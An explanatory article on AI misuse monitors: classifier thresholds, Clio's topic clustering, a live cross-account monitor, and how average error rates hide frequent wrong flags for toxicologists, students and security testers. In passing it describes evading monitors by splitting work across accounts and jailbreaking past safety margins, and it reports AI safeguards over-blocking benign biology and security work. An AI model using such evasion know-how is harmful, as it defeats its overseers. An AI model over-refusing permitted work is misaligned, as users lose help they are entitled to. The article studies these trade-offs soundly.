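# Who gets wrongly flagged when AI misuse monitors group users by topic

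## What misuse monitors do and what counts as a wrong flag

A misuse monitor is an automated system that checks requests to an AI model, and the model's answers, for signs of harmful use. Suppose two people ask a chatbot, in identical words, how much of a certain plant toxin kills an adult and how long it stays detectable in the blood. One is a toxicologist investigating an unexplained hospital death, and the other wants to poison a relative. A monitor that checks only the text will stop both or neither.

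According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, automated checks run on every request to Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models. The checks cover stored memory, files and web search results as well as the latest message, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, describes a two-stage check. A fast classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) first checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model trained to reason about safety rules determines whether the answer falls into a forbidden category. Because topic determines which conversations get the second check, a toxicologist will face it routinely, while someone planning a wedding rarely will.

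Besides the text, a monitor can use the account's history and metadata, such as where the account connects from. It has no access to the user's purpose, employer or authorisation. A user can state all of these, but a liar can write the same statement. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes someone who posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector while drafting documents for an anti-torpedo weapon that Anthropic believes was meant for the Chinese navy. A user who truthfully writes "I work in a hospital laboratory" gives the monitor the same kind of evidence as that person did. In security work, the missing fact is often a contract. The commands for breaking into a company's server are the same whether the user is committing a crime or the company has hired them to test its security.

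### Flags, thresholds and error rates

A flag is a monitor's decision to mark a request, conversation, account or group of requests as suspicious. Flagging the toxicologist is a false positive, or wrong flag, because the person was doing nothing the monitor was meant to catch. Failing to flag the poisoner is a false negative. Many monitors give each request a score and flag it if the score reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the monitor flags a question that scores 0.85 but not one that scores 0.75. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would flag both, so the monitor would catch more poisoners but also wrongly flag more toxicologists.

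Two measures of error are easy to confuse. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent users or requests that get flagged. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra together with its safeguards on biology questions, and OpenAI published the result: the system allowed 95.3% of the benign requests and refused 82.9% of those that SecureBio thought it should refuse. That is a false-positive rate of 4.7%, with 17.1% of the harmful requests getting through. (SecureBio counted evasive answers as refusals, so the figures describe the model and its monitors together.)

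Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on both those numbers and how many requests are harmful to begin with. Suppose 10,000 biology requests arrive and 10 are harmful. At SecureBio's rates, the system stops about 8 of the harmful requests and about 470 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 flags in 100 are correct. If half of the 10,000 were harmful, about 95 flags in 100 would be correct, even though a company could truthfully report the same false-positive rate in both cases.

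The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol model allowed 99% of the benign requests in SecureBio's test but refused only 66.2% of the harmful ones. Astra caught more harmful requests but wrongly flagged more than four times as many benign ones. Developers are under pressure to reduce both kinds of error. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which cites Wall Street Journal reporting, some users got step-by-step guides, while executives told staff that the models should not refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers.

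A flag can lead to a refusal, a fallback (a less capable model answers instead), a warning, a suspension, a report to the authorities, or none of these. OpenAI tells users on a help page that a notice about extra safety checks does not by itself mean they broke its rules.

### The request, the account and the cluster

The simplest way to monitor misuse is to judge each request on its own, but a monitor that does only this is easy to get around. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, notes in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that a malicious user can break a project into steps that look benign, or spread it over several accounts. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided weapons with Claude's help and had split its work so that no single session revealed its purpose. In another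 case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to get around European trade controls. The requests were for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and Anthropic concedes that each one looked mundane.

Sometimes a single action gives no indication of whether it is misuse. In an Alignment Science Blog post about models that operate a computer, Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site's interface or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and only the volume and pattern of the clicks distinguish the two.

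AI developers also judge accounts over time. A high volume of recent biology or cybersecurity requests that look risky can trigger additional checks at OpenAI, which warns that these may then run for a while on every request from the account, whatever its subject. A toxicologist may therefore wait longer for answers to questions unrelated to toxicology. For businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, the account can be a whole organisation. OpenAI's guide for these businesses, *Safety checks*, says that repeated high-risk requests to GPT-5 bring an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Businesses can attach an identifier to each end user, which lets OpenAI act against one person instead of everyone using the same account.

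A patient attacker asks a run of related questions about a dangerous subject, and so does a doctoral student writing a thesis on it. The Frontier Model Forum says that one drawback of monitoring accounts over time is the difficulty of defining an abusive pattern that does not also fit benign research.

The widest unit is the cluster, a group of requests or conversations with similar meanings, which can come from many accounts. Software first turns each text, or a summary of it, into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. "Which mushrooms damage the liver?" and "What fungi cause hepatic failure?" share almost no words but have similar embeddings. A standard grouping algorithm then puts texts whose embeddings lie close together into the same cluster. One cluster might hold several hundred conversations about liver-damaging mushrooms, from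 foragers, mycologists, worried parents and perhaps one poisoner. Everyone but the poisoner is an adjacent user, a person with lawful purposes whose requests closely resemble an attacker's.

Clusters expose abuse that nobody would find otherwise. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system of that name, which Anthropic uses to group conversations by subject. The system found a large cluster of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them.

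When a monitor groups users by topic, a person can come under suspicion because of what strangers typed. Tamkin and colleagues recognised that if a company automatically banned accounts for being in a suspicious cluster, it would ban some people who had broken no rule. In 2024, Anthropic took no automated action based on clusters alone and had authorised staff review the suspicious ones.

Accounts can be grouped by similar wording, but investigators also link accounts they believe the same people control. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a Russian team building software for attack drones, and the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. A monitor that looked only at content would have had little reason to flag those eight. They became suspect because of the link, and if Anthropic was right about it, no innocent person was harmed. Belonging to the same cluster is much weaker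 evidence than such a link, since two people can write about the same subject without having any other connection.

### Three kinds of wrong flag

The simplest kind of wrong flag is a misreading, in which the monitor takes harmless text for harmful text. To find these, Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). In clusters with many flags but low ratings, the researchers found people asking for help with their CVs, programmers asking questions that bordered on security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their monsters' combat statistics. They guessed that the CVs set off the classifiers because CVs are full of personal details, which also appear when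 someone is tracking a victim.

Newer systems still flag benign requests by mistake. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new cybersecurity classifier does so more often during routine coding and debugging.

In an innocent match, by contrast, the monitor reads the text correctly and the text is what an attacker would write, but the person who wrote it is innocent. The toxicologist at the start is an example. Biology has many such cases, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two. Scientists who make live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril was developed from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. Such work is called dual use because it serves both beneficial and harmful ends.

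Innocent matches are hard to count because it often never becomes clear whether the flagged user was innocent. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had cut off several scientists whose research with Claude could have helped to develop biological weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company could not tell whether the work was legitimate and acted out of caution. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* adds that the decision was based partly on attempts to conceal the activity. Concealment is evidence of misuse but not conclusive, since a scientist guarding an unpublished result may also be vague about it. Nobody outside the company can say whether those bans were wrong flags, and Anthropic may not know either.

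The remaining kind is the deliberate block, in which the developer blocks a class of requests it knows is mostly harmless. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions because it had not yet built a classifier that could separate out the dangerous ones well enough, and the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Even after refining the classifier, Anthropic kept a safety margin by still blocking some probably harmless requests to be surer of catching harmful ones. A student who asked at launch how an antidote works and got a fallback met a deliberate block, because the monitor was working as its designers intended.

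The different kinds of wrong flag need different remedies. A better classifier corrects misreadings and lets a developer narrow its deliberate blocks. It can't prevent an innocent match, because the text doesn't contain the information that would show the user is innocent.

### Why people disagree about error rates

Disagreements about how often monitors get it wrong are frequently about which of these kinds of wrong flags to count. Tamkin and colleagues looked for wrong flags by treating a model's rating of the conversation as the truth. Their method could find a misread CV, but not an honest toxicologist whose question sounded alarming, because the model would have rated it as alarming too. A low error rate on such a test suggests that the monitor rarely flags job applicants by mistake, but it is almost no evidence of how often the monitor wrongly flags toxicologists.

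Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope, and at Fable 5's launch it also counted harmless biology questions caught by the broad block. In August 2026 it announced that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Much of the benefit went to people asking about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Questions on dual-use subjects, including toxicology, virology and molecular design, still fall back. When the classifier fires on a professional toxicologist's question, it is therefore working as specified, so the flag isn't a false positive under the scope-based definition, though the toxicologist would consider it one.

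OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards on the company's Sol model block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those on earlier models, and that they can create friction for benign users. "Potentially harmful" describes the activity, so the figure doesn't show how many of the people behind it were attackers and how many were security staff testing their own systems.

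Anthropic uses both ways of counting in its guidance to Fable 5 users. It advises against using the model for professional biology research, because a large fraction of dual-use biology questions will fall back. It also lists biology among the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest. The two statements are consistent if a block on a working biologist counts as a correct flag. Anthropic's billing also reflects this choice. It charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has produced any output, which it says disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but it doesn't charge for such blocks on cybersecurity requests.

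## How separate requests are grouped into a suspicious cluster

Suppose three groups of people ask the same chatbot about anthrax in one week. A microbiology class of 120 students has a problem set on how the bacterium's spores survive outside the body. Four reporters are preparing an anniversary article on the letters that carried anthrax through the US post in 2001. A criminal ring with five accounts wants to mail anthrax itself. Their questions overlap, so whether the students and reporters come under suspicion depends on how the monitor clusters requests and what happens to a cluster that looks suspicious.

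Researchers have described two systems in enough detail to trace how each would treat these people. Anthropic's Clio, from 2024, sorts a batch of past conversations into clusters for staff to examine. A newer experimental monitor from the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University groups requests as they arrive and can immediately refuse one because of what other people asked.

### From conversation to cluster in Clio

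Anthropic can run Clio on a random sample of conversations or filter them by subject first. Before the 2024 US elections, a Claude model checked whether each conversation related to American politics, even loosely, and Clio clustered only those that did. A similar filter for dangerous pathogens would pick up all three groups asking about anthrax.

Clio then extracts facets, single attributes of a conversation such as its language, its length or what the user wanted. Ordinary code can count the messages, while a small Claude model summarizes what the user wanted in at most two sentences. It is told to be specific about harmful subjects, to assume neither good nor bad faith, and to leave out every proper noun. Tamkin and colleagues designed the summaries this way to protect privacy, but names can be good evidence of innocence. A reporter who mentions her newspaper and a student who mentions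 his university may both be summarized as a user who asked how long anthrax spores survive.

Raters who checked 200 summaries judged 96% of them accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations on several subjects sometimes left out some of the user's requests, and typically kept the more harmful ones. For example, if a student spent an evening asking about cell membranes and a cover letter, with one question about spores, the summary passed to the next step could mention only the spores.

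Next, Clio converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, and the k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into k clusters. The algorithm places k centres among the embeddings and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, reassigns the conversations, and repeats until the clusters barely change. Anthropic's staff choose k. A small k would probably put everyone who asked about anthrax into one cluster, while a large k might separate the problem set from the questions about the post. Anthropic sometimes uses many thousands of clusters but keeps the exact values of k secret, so outsiders can't tell how coarse the groups are. Anthropic withholds the values because they would reveal how much coordinated activity could pass unnoticed.

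K-means puts every conversation into some cluster, even one that resembles nothing else in the batch. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations spread out continuously instead of forming well-separated clumps, so the boundaries k-means draws may not match any real gaps. If a reporter and a colleague ask about a contaminated sorting office in slightly different words, k-means might group one with the students and the other with the ring.

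Reviewers who checked 5,904 assignments found that on average 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. That figure measures mistakes about subject matter, so a reporter who shares an anthrax cluster with the ring counts as correctly placed. In a separate test on invented conversations, Clio identified the right broad subject 94% of the time for everyday topics, with similar results in all 15 languages tested, but only 84% of the time for topics such as drug manufacture and extremist violence. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the model's evasiveness about such material, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations. Even so, the gap is a reason to expect more misplaced conversations in the clusters that staff are most likely to investigate.

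A larger Claude model then writes a title and a short description for each cluster, using 50 summaries drawn at random from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside. Suppose each person in the example had one conversation. If all 129 conversations are in one cluster, a sample of 50 will contain about two of the ring's summaries on average, so the title will probably be about coursework and the ring will be easy to miss. If the class has its own cluster and the reporters share one with the ring, five of that cluster's nine summaries come from criminals, and the title may well describe what they want.

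Finally, Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so that staff can start from a few dozen broad headings. A model proposes the headings, merges duplicates and assigns each cluster to the heading that fits best. It is told to slightly favour headings that clearly describe harmful behaviour, because specific headings are more useful for enforcement. A cluster about the 2001 anthrax letters could go under history or biological weapons, and this instruction makes it a little more likely that there is a biological weapons heading. The effect is probably small, since reviewers judged 97% of the headings they checked to be accurate.

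### What staff do with a suspicious cluster

When Anthropic uses Clio to study how people use Claude, it discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any whose description reveals private information. Safety runs skip both steps, and a few authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Four reporters, who might be too few to appear in a usage study, can therefore form their own visible cluster in a safety run.

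Staff have thousands of clusters to choose from and need a way to decide where to look. One option is to colour Clio's map of clusters by the scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers. If the classifiers flag all five of the ring's conversations and nobody else's, about 4% of conversations in the cluster of 129 are flagged, and staff will probably look elsewhere. In the cluster of nine, 56% are flagged. The reporters typed the same questions in both cases, but staff are likely to open their conversations only in the second.

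Clusters can also help people whom a classifier has wrongly flagged, because a cluster of flagged CVs points to a fault in the classifier that would look like an oddity in a single case. Tamkin and colleagues found the wrongly flagged CVs, programming questions and Dungeons & Dragons statistics this way in a sample of 500,000 conversations, along with a harmless cluster about choosing profile pictures.

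The reported correlation of 0.71 between a Claude model's concern ratings and the classifiers' flag rates means that differences in concern account for only about half the variation in flag rates between clusters (0.71² ≈ 0.5). The comparison also uses averages for whole clusters, so it can't show how often the classifiers and the rating model agree on individual conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues treat clusters as leads for further investigation. They warn that Clio can't definitively establish what a user intends, and that automated action based only on its output would need more rigorous analysis and human oversight to be accurate and fair. For this reason, Anthropic had a rule in 2024 against automated action based on clusters alone.

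Anthropic has described its monitoring several times since. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (February 2025), describes a companion system that typically examines one user at a time. A model summarises each of the user's interactions, then summarises the summaries and grades the overall pattern for harm. Staff read the interactions that the model cites, along with a random sample of others, and act only if they confirm a violation. Staff using this method would judge a reporter by her own requests, regardless of what the ring had typed.

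Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) similarly separates measurement from enforcement. Topic clusters show how people use Claude and can inform the design of safeguards, while classifiers and patterns of violations on an account lead to blocks, warnings and bans.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) concerns rival developers who train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. By February 2026 Anthropic had built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. A single request for careful data analysis is unremarkable, but variations on one arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. To trace the distillation campaigns to particular companies, Anthropic also used IP addresses and other metadata, which are stronger evidence of a connection than a shared subject. Anthropic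 doesn't say whether its new tools can restrict an account before a person has looked at it, or whether the 2024 rule still holds. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but hasn't published how many of those cases began with a cluster.

Human review protects users only if the reviewers can recognise a mistake. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic mistakenly suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. The accounts shared an employer rather than a topic. The Indian broadcaster NDTV quotes the notice Belo received, in which Anthropic said its team had reviewed the automated signals to validate them. Anthropic later restored access, and Belo's chief technology officer said the suspension had apparently been a false positive.

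### A monitor that groups requests as they arrive

Clio analyzes past conversations, which is often too late to stop an attack in progress. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) present a monitor for live traffic, aimed at hackers who divide a job among many accounts. They tested it on simulated traffic, so its effect on a real company's customers is unknown.

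Each incoming request first gets a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1 from an ordinary monitor, which considers only that conversation. The monitor then computes an embedding, *e*, of the conversation so far. Regrouping every past conversation each time someone sends a message would be far too slow. Instead, the monitor stores the centre, or centroid, of each existing cluster and finds the closest one:

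$$j^{\star} = \arg\max_{1 \le j \le M} \langle e, c_j \rangle$$

Here *M* is the number of clusters and *c<sub>j</sub>* is the centroid of cluster *j*. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. If the lists are all scaled to the same size, a larger inner product means the texts are more similar. The formula picks the cluster *j*★ with the largest inner product.

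Real embeddings contain many numbers, but this example uses only two. Suppose the anthrax cluster has the centroid (0.8, 0.6) and a cluster about wedding planning has (−0.6, 0.8). A new request has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Its inner product with the anthrax centroid is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and with the wedding centroid it is −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28, so the anthrax cluster is closer.

The monitor then compares the inner product, 0.96, with a routing threshold, τ<sub>route</sub>. If the inner product is lower, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise the request joins the anthrax cluster and shifts its centroid slightly. Brown and colleagues tuned the threshold during their experiments and don't give its value. A low threshold produces broad clusters, in which a student is more likely to be grouped with criminals.

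Every cluster has a buffer, a file of earlier suspicious requests and their scores. The monitor removes duplicates and sorts the rest from most to least suspicious. Most requests go through no further steps, and the added delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic.

A request can go on to a second check because its own score is high, though not high enough for an outright refusal, or because its cluster has accumulated enough evidence from other people's sessions. To test for the second, the monitor adds up the highest few scores in the buffer and compares the total with a threshold. It also requires a minimum number of entries above a certain score, so that one alarming request isn't enough.

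In the second check, a language model reads the new request together with the most suspicious entries in the buffer, then allows or refuses the request. A request can reach this check even if its own score is very low.

### How one person's request affects the next person

Brown and colleagues designed their monitor for cyberattacks, but the same mechanism could work for other subjects, including anthrax. The example below uses invented scores and thresholds. The second check begins when the three highest scores in the buffer are each at least 0.5 and add up to at least 1.7.

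| When | Who asks | Score | Three highest scores added up | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | First student | 0.55 | 0.55 | Immediate answer |
| Tuesday | Reporter | 0.60 | 1.15 | Immediate answer |
| Wednesday morning | Second student | 0.20 | 1.35 | Immediate answer |
| Wednesday afternoon | Member of the ring | 0.70 | 1.85 | Second check |
| Thursday | Third student | 0.20 | 1.85 | Second check |

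The second and third students could have asked the same question in slightly different words. The second got an immediate answer, but the third had to wait while a model read her question alongside three strangers' questions, because a criminal had sent a request in between. The criminal's request brought the total to 1.7 only because the first student's and the reporter's requests had already added to it. The third student would have faced the same check if another reporter, rather than a criminal, had asked the question that scored 0.70.

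If the model finds a harmful pattern, it refuses the latest request, even though the person who sent it may not have sent the requests that provided the evidence.

Under its instructions, the reviewing model treats offensive steps repeated across sessions as strong evidence of systematic misuse, and repetition within one session as weaker evidence. That makes sense for an attack divided among accounts, but a class of 120 students also produces repetition across sessions. If 40 of them paste the same homework question word for word, removing duplicates can reduce the copies to one entry, but 40 paraphrases could remain as 40 entries. Khilar (2026) argues in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that ordinary users coordinate too, for example through homework deadlines or company scripts, so a monitor can pick out an attacker's accounts only when they look more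 unusual than every innocent group that week.

The reviewing model receives scores, session identifiers, conversation excerpts and a summary of the cluster. Unless the students mention their course, it may have no evidence that 40 sessions belong to classmates. Its instructions offer some protection. It must not refuse a request solely because the request mentions a vulnerability or a practice exercise, and it should allow requests when the evidence is isolated, defensive or educational. This may help a student who mentions the problem set. A reporter has less protection because the instructions don't mention journalism, although questions about the history of an attack may not look like an attack. Brown and colleagues also included a note that the policy is deliberately conservative and can block legitimate defensive security work.

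During two months of testing, the team also found that ambiguous examples could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause a high false-positive rate. In the anthrax example, the reporter's borderline question on Tuesday might still count against someone who joined the cluster much later.

The fix was to remove duplicates, rank the remaining entries by suspiciousness and show the reviewing model only the top few. Weaker entries then drop out when stronger ones arrive. A harmless question with a high score would stay near the top, though, and Brown and colleagues describe no rule for removing old entries. They also don't report how much the fix reduced wrong flags.

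### How often the monitor was wrong, and about whom

Brown and colleagues mixed conversations from 50 attack tasks into a background of benign traffic and repeated the test five times with new background samples. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a benign conversation as wrongly flagged if the monitor refused any request in it. The table compares their monitor with an ordinary one that judges each conversation separately.

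| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Each conversation separately | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Each conversation separately | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Each conversation separately, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

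Both monitors did worse when attacks were rarer. With 100 benign conversations for every attack conversation, the new monitor had to wrongly flag 4.30% of benign conversations to catch 85% of attacks. In a test with 27,200 benign conversations, that would be about 1,170. The ordinary monitor would have wrongly flagged about 2,450 to catch the same share. Combining evidence across accounts was therefore better for the average benign user in this simulation.

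The benign traffic that represented the average user came from records of coding agents and web tasks, such as fixing reported software bugs, working at a command line and navigating websites. Few of these tasks resemble an attack, so a false-positive rate measured on them may be a poor guide to how often a monitor would wrongly flag someone who tests companies' defenses for a living, or a researcher who spends the day reproducing known vulnerabilities.

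The definition of an attack adds to the uncertainty. The test policy allowed defensive security work but prohibited capture-the-flag exercises, in which people practise by breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. Brown and colleagues adopted this rule to have realistic tasks to test against, and they say they aren't arguing for refusing such exercises in practice. But their scoring would count refusing a student who was practising lawfully as catching an attacker.

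The monitor can focus on clusters that already contain suspicious requests, so it wrongly flags fewer people for the same share of attacks caught. Its remaining wrong flags therefore probably disproportionately affect people who work on the same subjects as attackers, but the simulation included too few of these people to measure the size of this effect.

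## How a low overall error rate hides a high one for a small group

A company could also overlook adjacent users in its own error figures. In an invented example, an AI service has 1,000,000 users, including 20 attackers and 2,000 adjacent users, such as toxicologists and people who test companies' defences. Its monitor flags 90% of the attackers, 30% of the adjacent users and 0.1% of everyone else.

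| Group | Users | Share flagged | Users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Adjacent users | 2,000 | 30% | 600 |
| Everyone else | 997,980 | 0.1% | 998 |

The overall false-positive rate is the average of the rates for the two innocent groups, weighted by their size:

$$\text{overall rate} = (\text{share of adjacent users} \times \text{their rate}) + (\text{share of others} \times \text{their rate})$$

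$$0.002 \times 0.30 + 0.998 \times 0.001 \approx 0.0016$$

The company could truthfully report that it wrongly flags 0.16% of innocent users, or about 1 in 625. An adjacent user's chance of being wrongly flagged is almost 1 in 3. Adjacent users make up 0.2% of the innocent population but receive 600 of the 1,598 wrong flags, or 38%. Only 18 of the 1,616 total flags are correct, a precision of about 1.1%.

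The overall rate also changes little when the monitor treats the small group differently. If it wrongly flagged 60% of adjacent users instead of 30%, the overall rate would rise only to 0.22%. If engineers halved the rate for everyone else, the overall rate would fall to 0.11%. The company could then announce that it had cut wrong flags by almost a third, even though toxicologists would be wrongly flagged as often as before.

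Publishing a separate rate for adjacent users would reveal the difference. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this in its benchmark, giving one figure for wrongly blocked requests that match harmful ones in content and another for wrongly blocked requests that are unrelated.

### How wrong flags accumulate

The example counts people, but companies often measure errors per request, and someone who sends many requests has many chances of a wrong flag. If each harmless request has the same independent chance *q* of a wrong flag, the chance of at least one in *n* requests is

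$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If each request has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly flagged, a person who sends 10 requests has about a 5% chance of at least one wrong flag, and a person who sends 200 has a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

Independence between errors is a strong assumption, because a classifier's output depends on a request's subject and wording, and most people keep asking about the same subjects in the same way. If it wrongly flags one of a virologist's questions, it will probably wrongly flag the next one too. The table shows three ways errors could be distributed among innocent users who each send 200 requests. In all three, the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of requests.

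| Distribution of errors | Users wrongly flagged at least once | Average wrong flags for each of those users | Users with five or more wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 0.5% chance | 63% | 1.6 | 0.4% |
| 1% of users have a 50% chance on each request, and the rest have none | 1% | 100 | 1% |
| The monitor flags every request from 0.5% of users, and none from the rest | 0.5% | 200 | 0.5% |

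Correlated errors affect far fewer people than independent ones, but each person affected gets many more wrong flags. A wrongly flagged user can usually reword the question and carry on if errors are independent, but if they are correlated, the reworded question will probably be flagged too. A company that punishes repeated flags, as OpenAI does when it cuts off organisations for repeated high-risk requests, could then sanction someone for trying to get around a mistake. The same people would also tend to reach the number of flags that triggers a sanction month after month, whereas independent errors would affect different people each month.

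A per-request error rate doesn't show which of these patterns is occurring. To show that, a company would have to count wrong flags per person and publish the distribution.

### What "less than 5% of sessions" covers

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. This figure combines correct and wrong blocks, since a session counts once whether the safeguards stopped a hacker or a student. It therefore puts an upper limit on the share of sessions with a wrong block, but the false-positive rate can't be calculated from it.

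The figure also averages over every subject. If 2% of sessions concerned biology or chemistry and 95% of those included a fallback, they would add only 1.9 percentage points to the overall figure. If 3% of the remaining sessions also had a fallback, the total would be about 4.8%, and Anthropic's statement would still be true. So the average could be low even though Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. On its help page, Anthropic tells people who use Fable for cybersecurity to expect high fallback rates.

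Outside tests of Fable 5 found very different rates of fallback and refusal depending on the subjects they included. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports several of these results. On a set of ten tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, the model fell back in roughly 8% of tasks, mostly in science. On Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long multi-step tasks, it refused about 35% of tasks.

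Another testing firm, Vals AI, scored Fable 5 twice. In one version, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 could answer whatever Fable 5 refused, and in the other each refusal counted as a failure. The overall score was 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% without it. Someone who looked only at those scores would have missed how much refusals mattered on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and the model's rank from second to 94th. Test questions aren't a sample of what customers ask, so these figures don't estimate how many people the safeguards affected.

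A small test without a named author, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows that a high average can also hide large differences between subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, or 36%. They blocked all 15 on school biology and none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The average describes neither set of subjects well, and it would change if the test contained more philosophy questions. Because the test had only 45 questions in the subjects with no blocks, the true block rate for those subjects could plausibly be as high as about 6%.

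Averages can also mislead about improvements. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that the model's cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60% fewer false positives. It also said there that users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Interventions include correct blocks, so the two statements are equivalent only if correct and wrong blocks fell in the same proportion or nearly all the blocks had been wrong. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, still get a fallback when they do penetration testing, so they may have noticed much less improvement than the average programmer.

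Anthropic does test some groups separately. For its *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5.1, the company sampled security-related sessions and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 had, though more than the company's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 models. Defenders learn much more from this result than from a rate across all customers. The test still leaves out penetration testers who have a signed contract but whose commands look offensive, because the grading model would not have classed their sessions as purely defensive.

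### Choosing the threshold

Choosing a threshold means comparing the cost of missed attackers with the cost of wrong flags. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *L* the average loss from answering a harmful request, and *B* the average cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{B}{B + L}$$

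Suppose a wrong block wastes $10 worth of someone's time, and answering a harmful request causes an average loss of $10,000. The company should then block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. In the invented service, 20 of the 2,020 people who ask about dangerous subjects are attackers. If everyone in this group sends the same number of requests, and all the attackers' requests are harmful, a request from the group has about a 1% chance of being harmful. That is ten times the threshold, so the company should block all 2,020 people, even though 99% of them are innocent.

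If a wrong block costs $500, perhaps because it delays a repair to a hospital's software, the threshold rises to 4.8% and the company should answer instead of blocking. It should also answer if attackers could get equally good help elsewhere 99 times out of 100. A block would then prevent an average loss of only $100, so if a wrong block costs $10, the threshold would be 9%.

A developer that adopts a safety margin sets a low threshold for blocking requests. In its June 2026 post on cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic says a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass safeguards. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only the probably harmless requests in the margin, and would need a stronger technique to reach the dangerous ones.

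Anthropic set a much larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic chose the wide margin partly because the model was dangerous and partly, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, because it wanted to launch sooner.

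The margin's width and the classifier's accuracy can change separately. Anthropic chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking than its predecessors. Anthropic still expected fewer wrong flags than at Fable 5's launch because it had improved the classifier and narrowed what it blocked.

The harm from a wrong block, *B*, also differs between users, and a single threshold doesn't account for this. When Fable 5 launched, a flagged request in Anthropic's own apps went automatically to Opus 4.8. Developers who connected their software directly to the model got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. The same classifier decision could therefore give one biologist a slightly worse answer and halt another's automated analysis.

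### Whether a rare catastrophe justifies many wrong blocks

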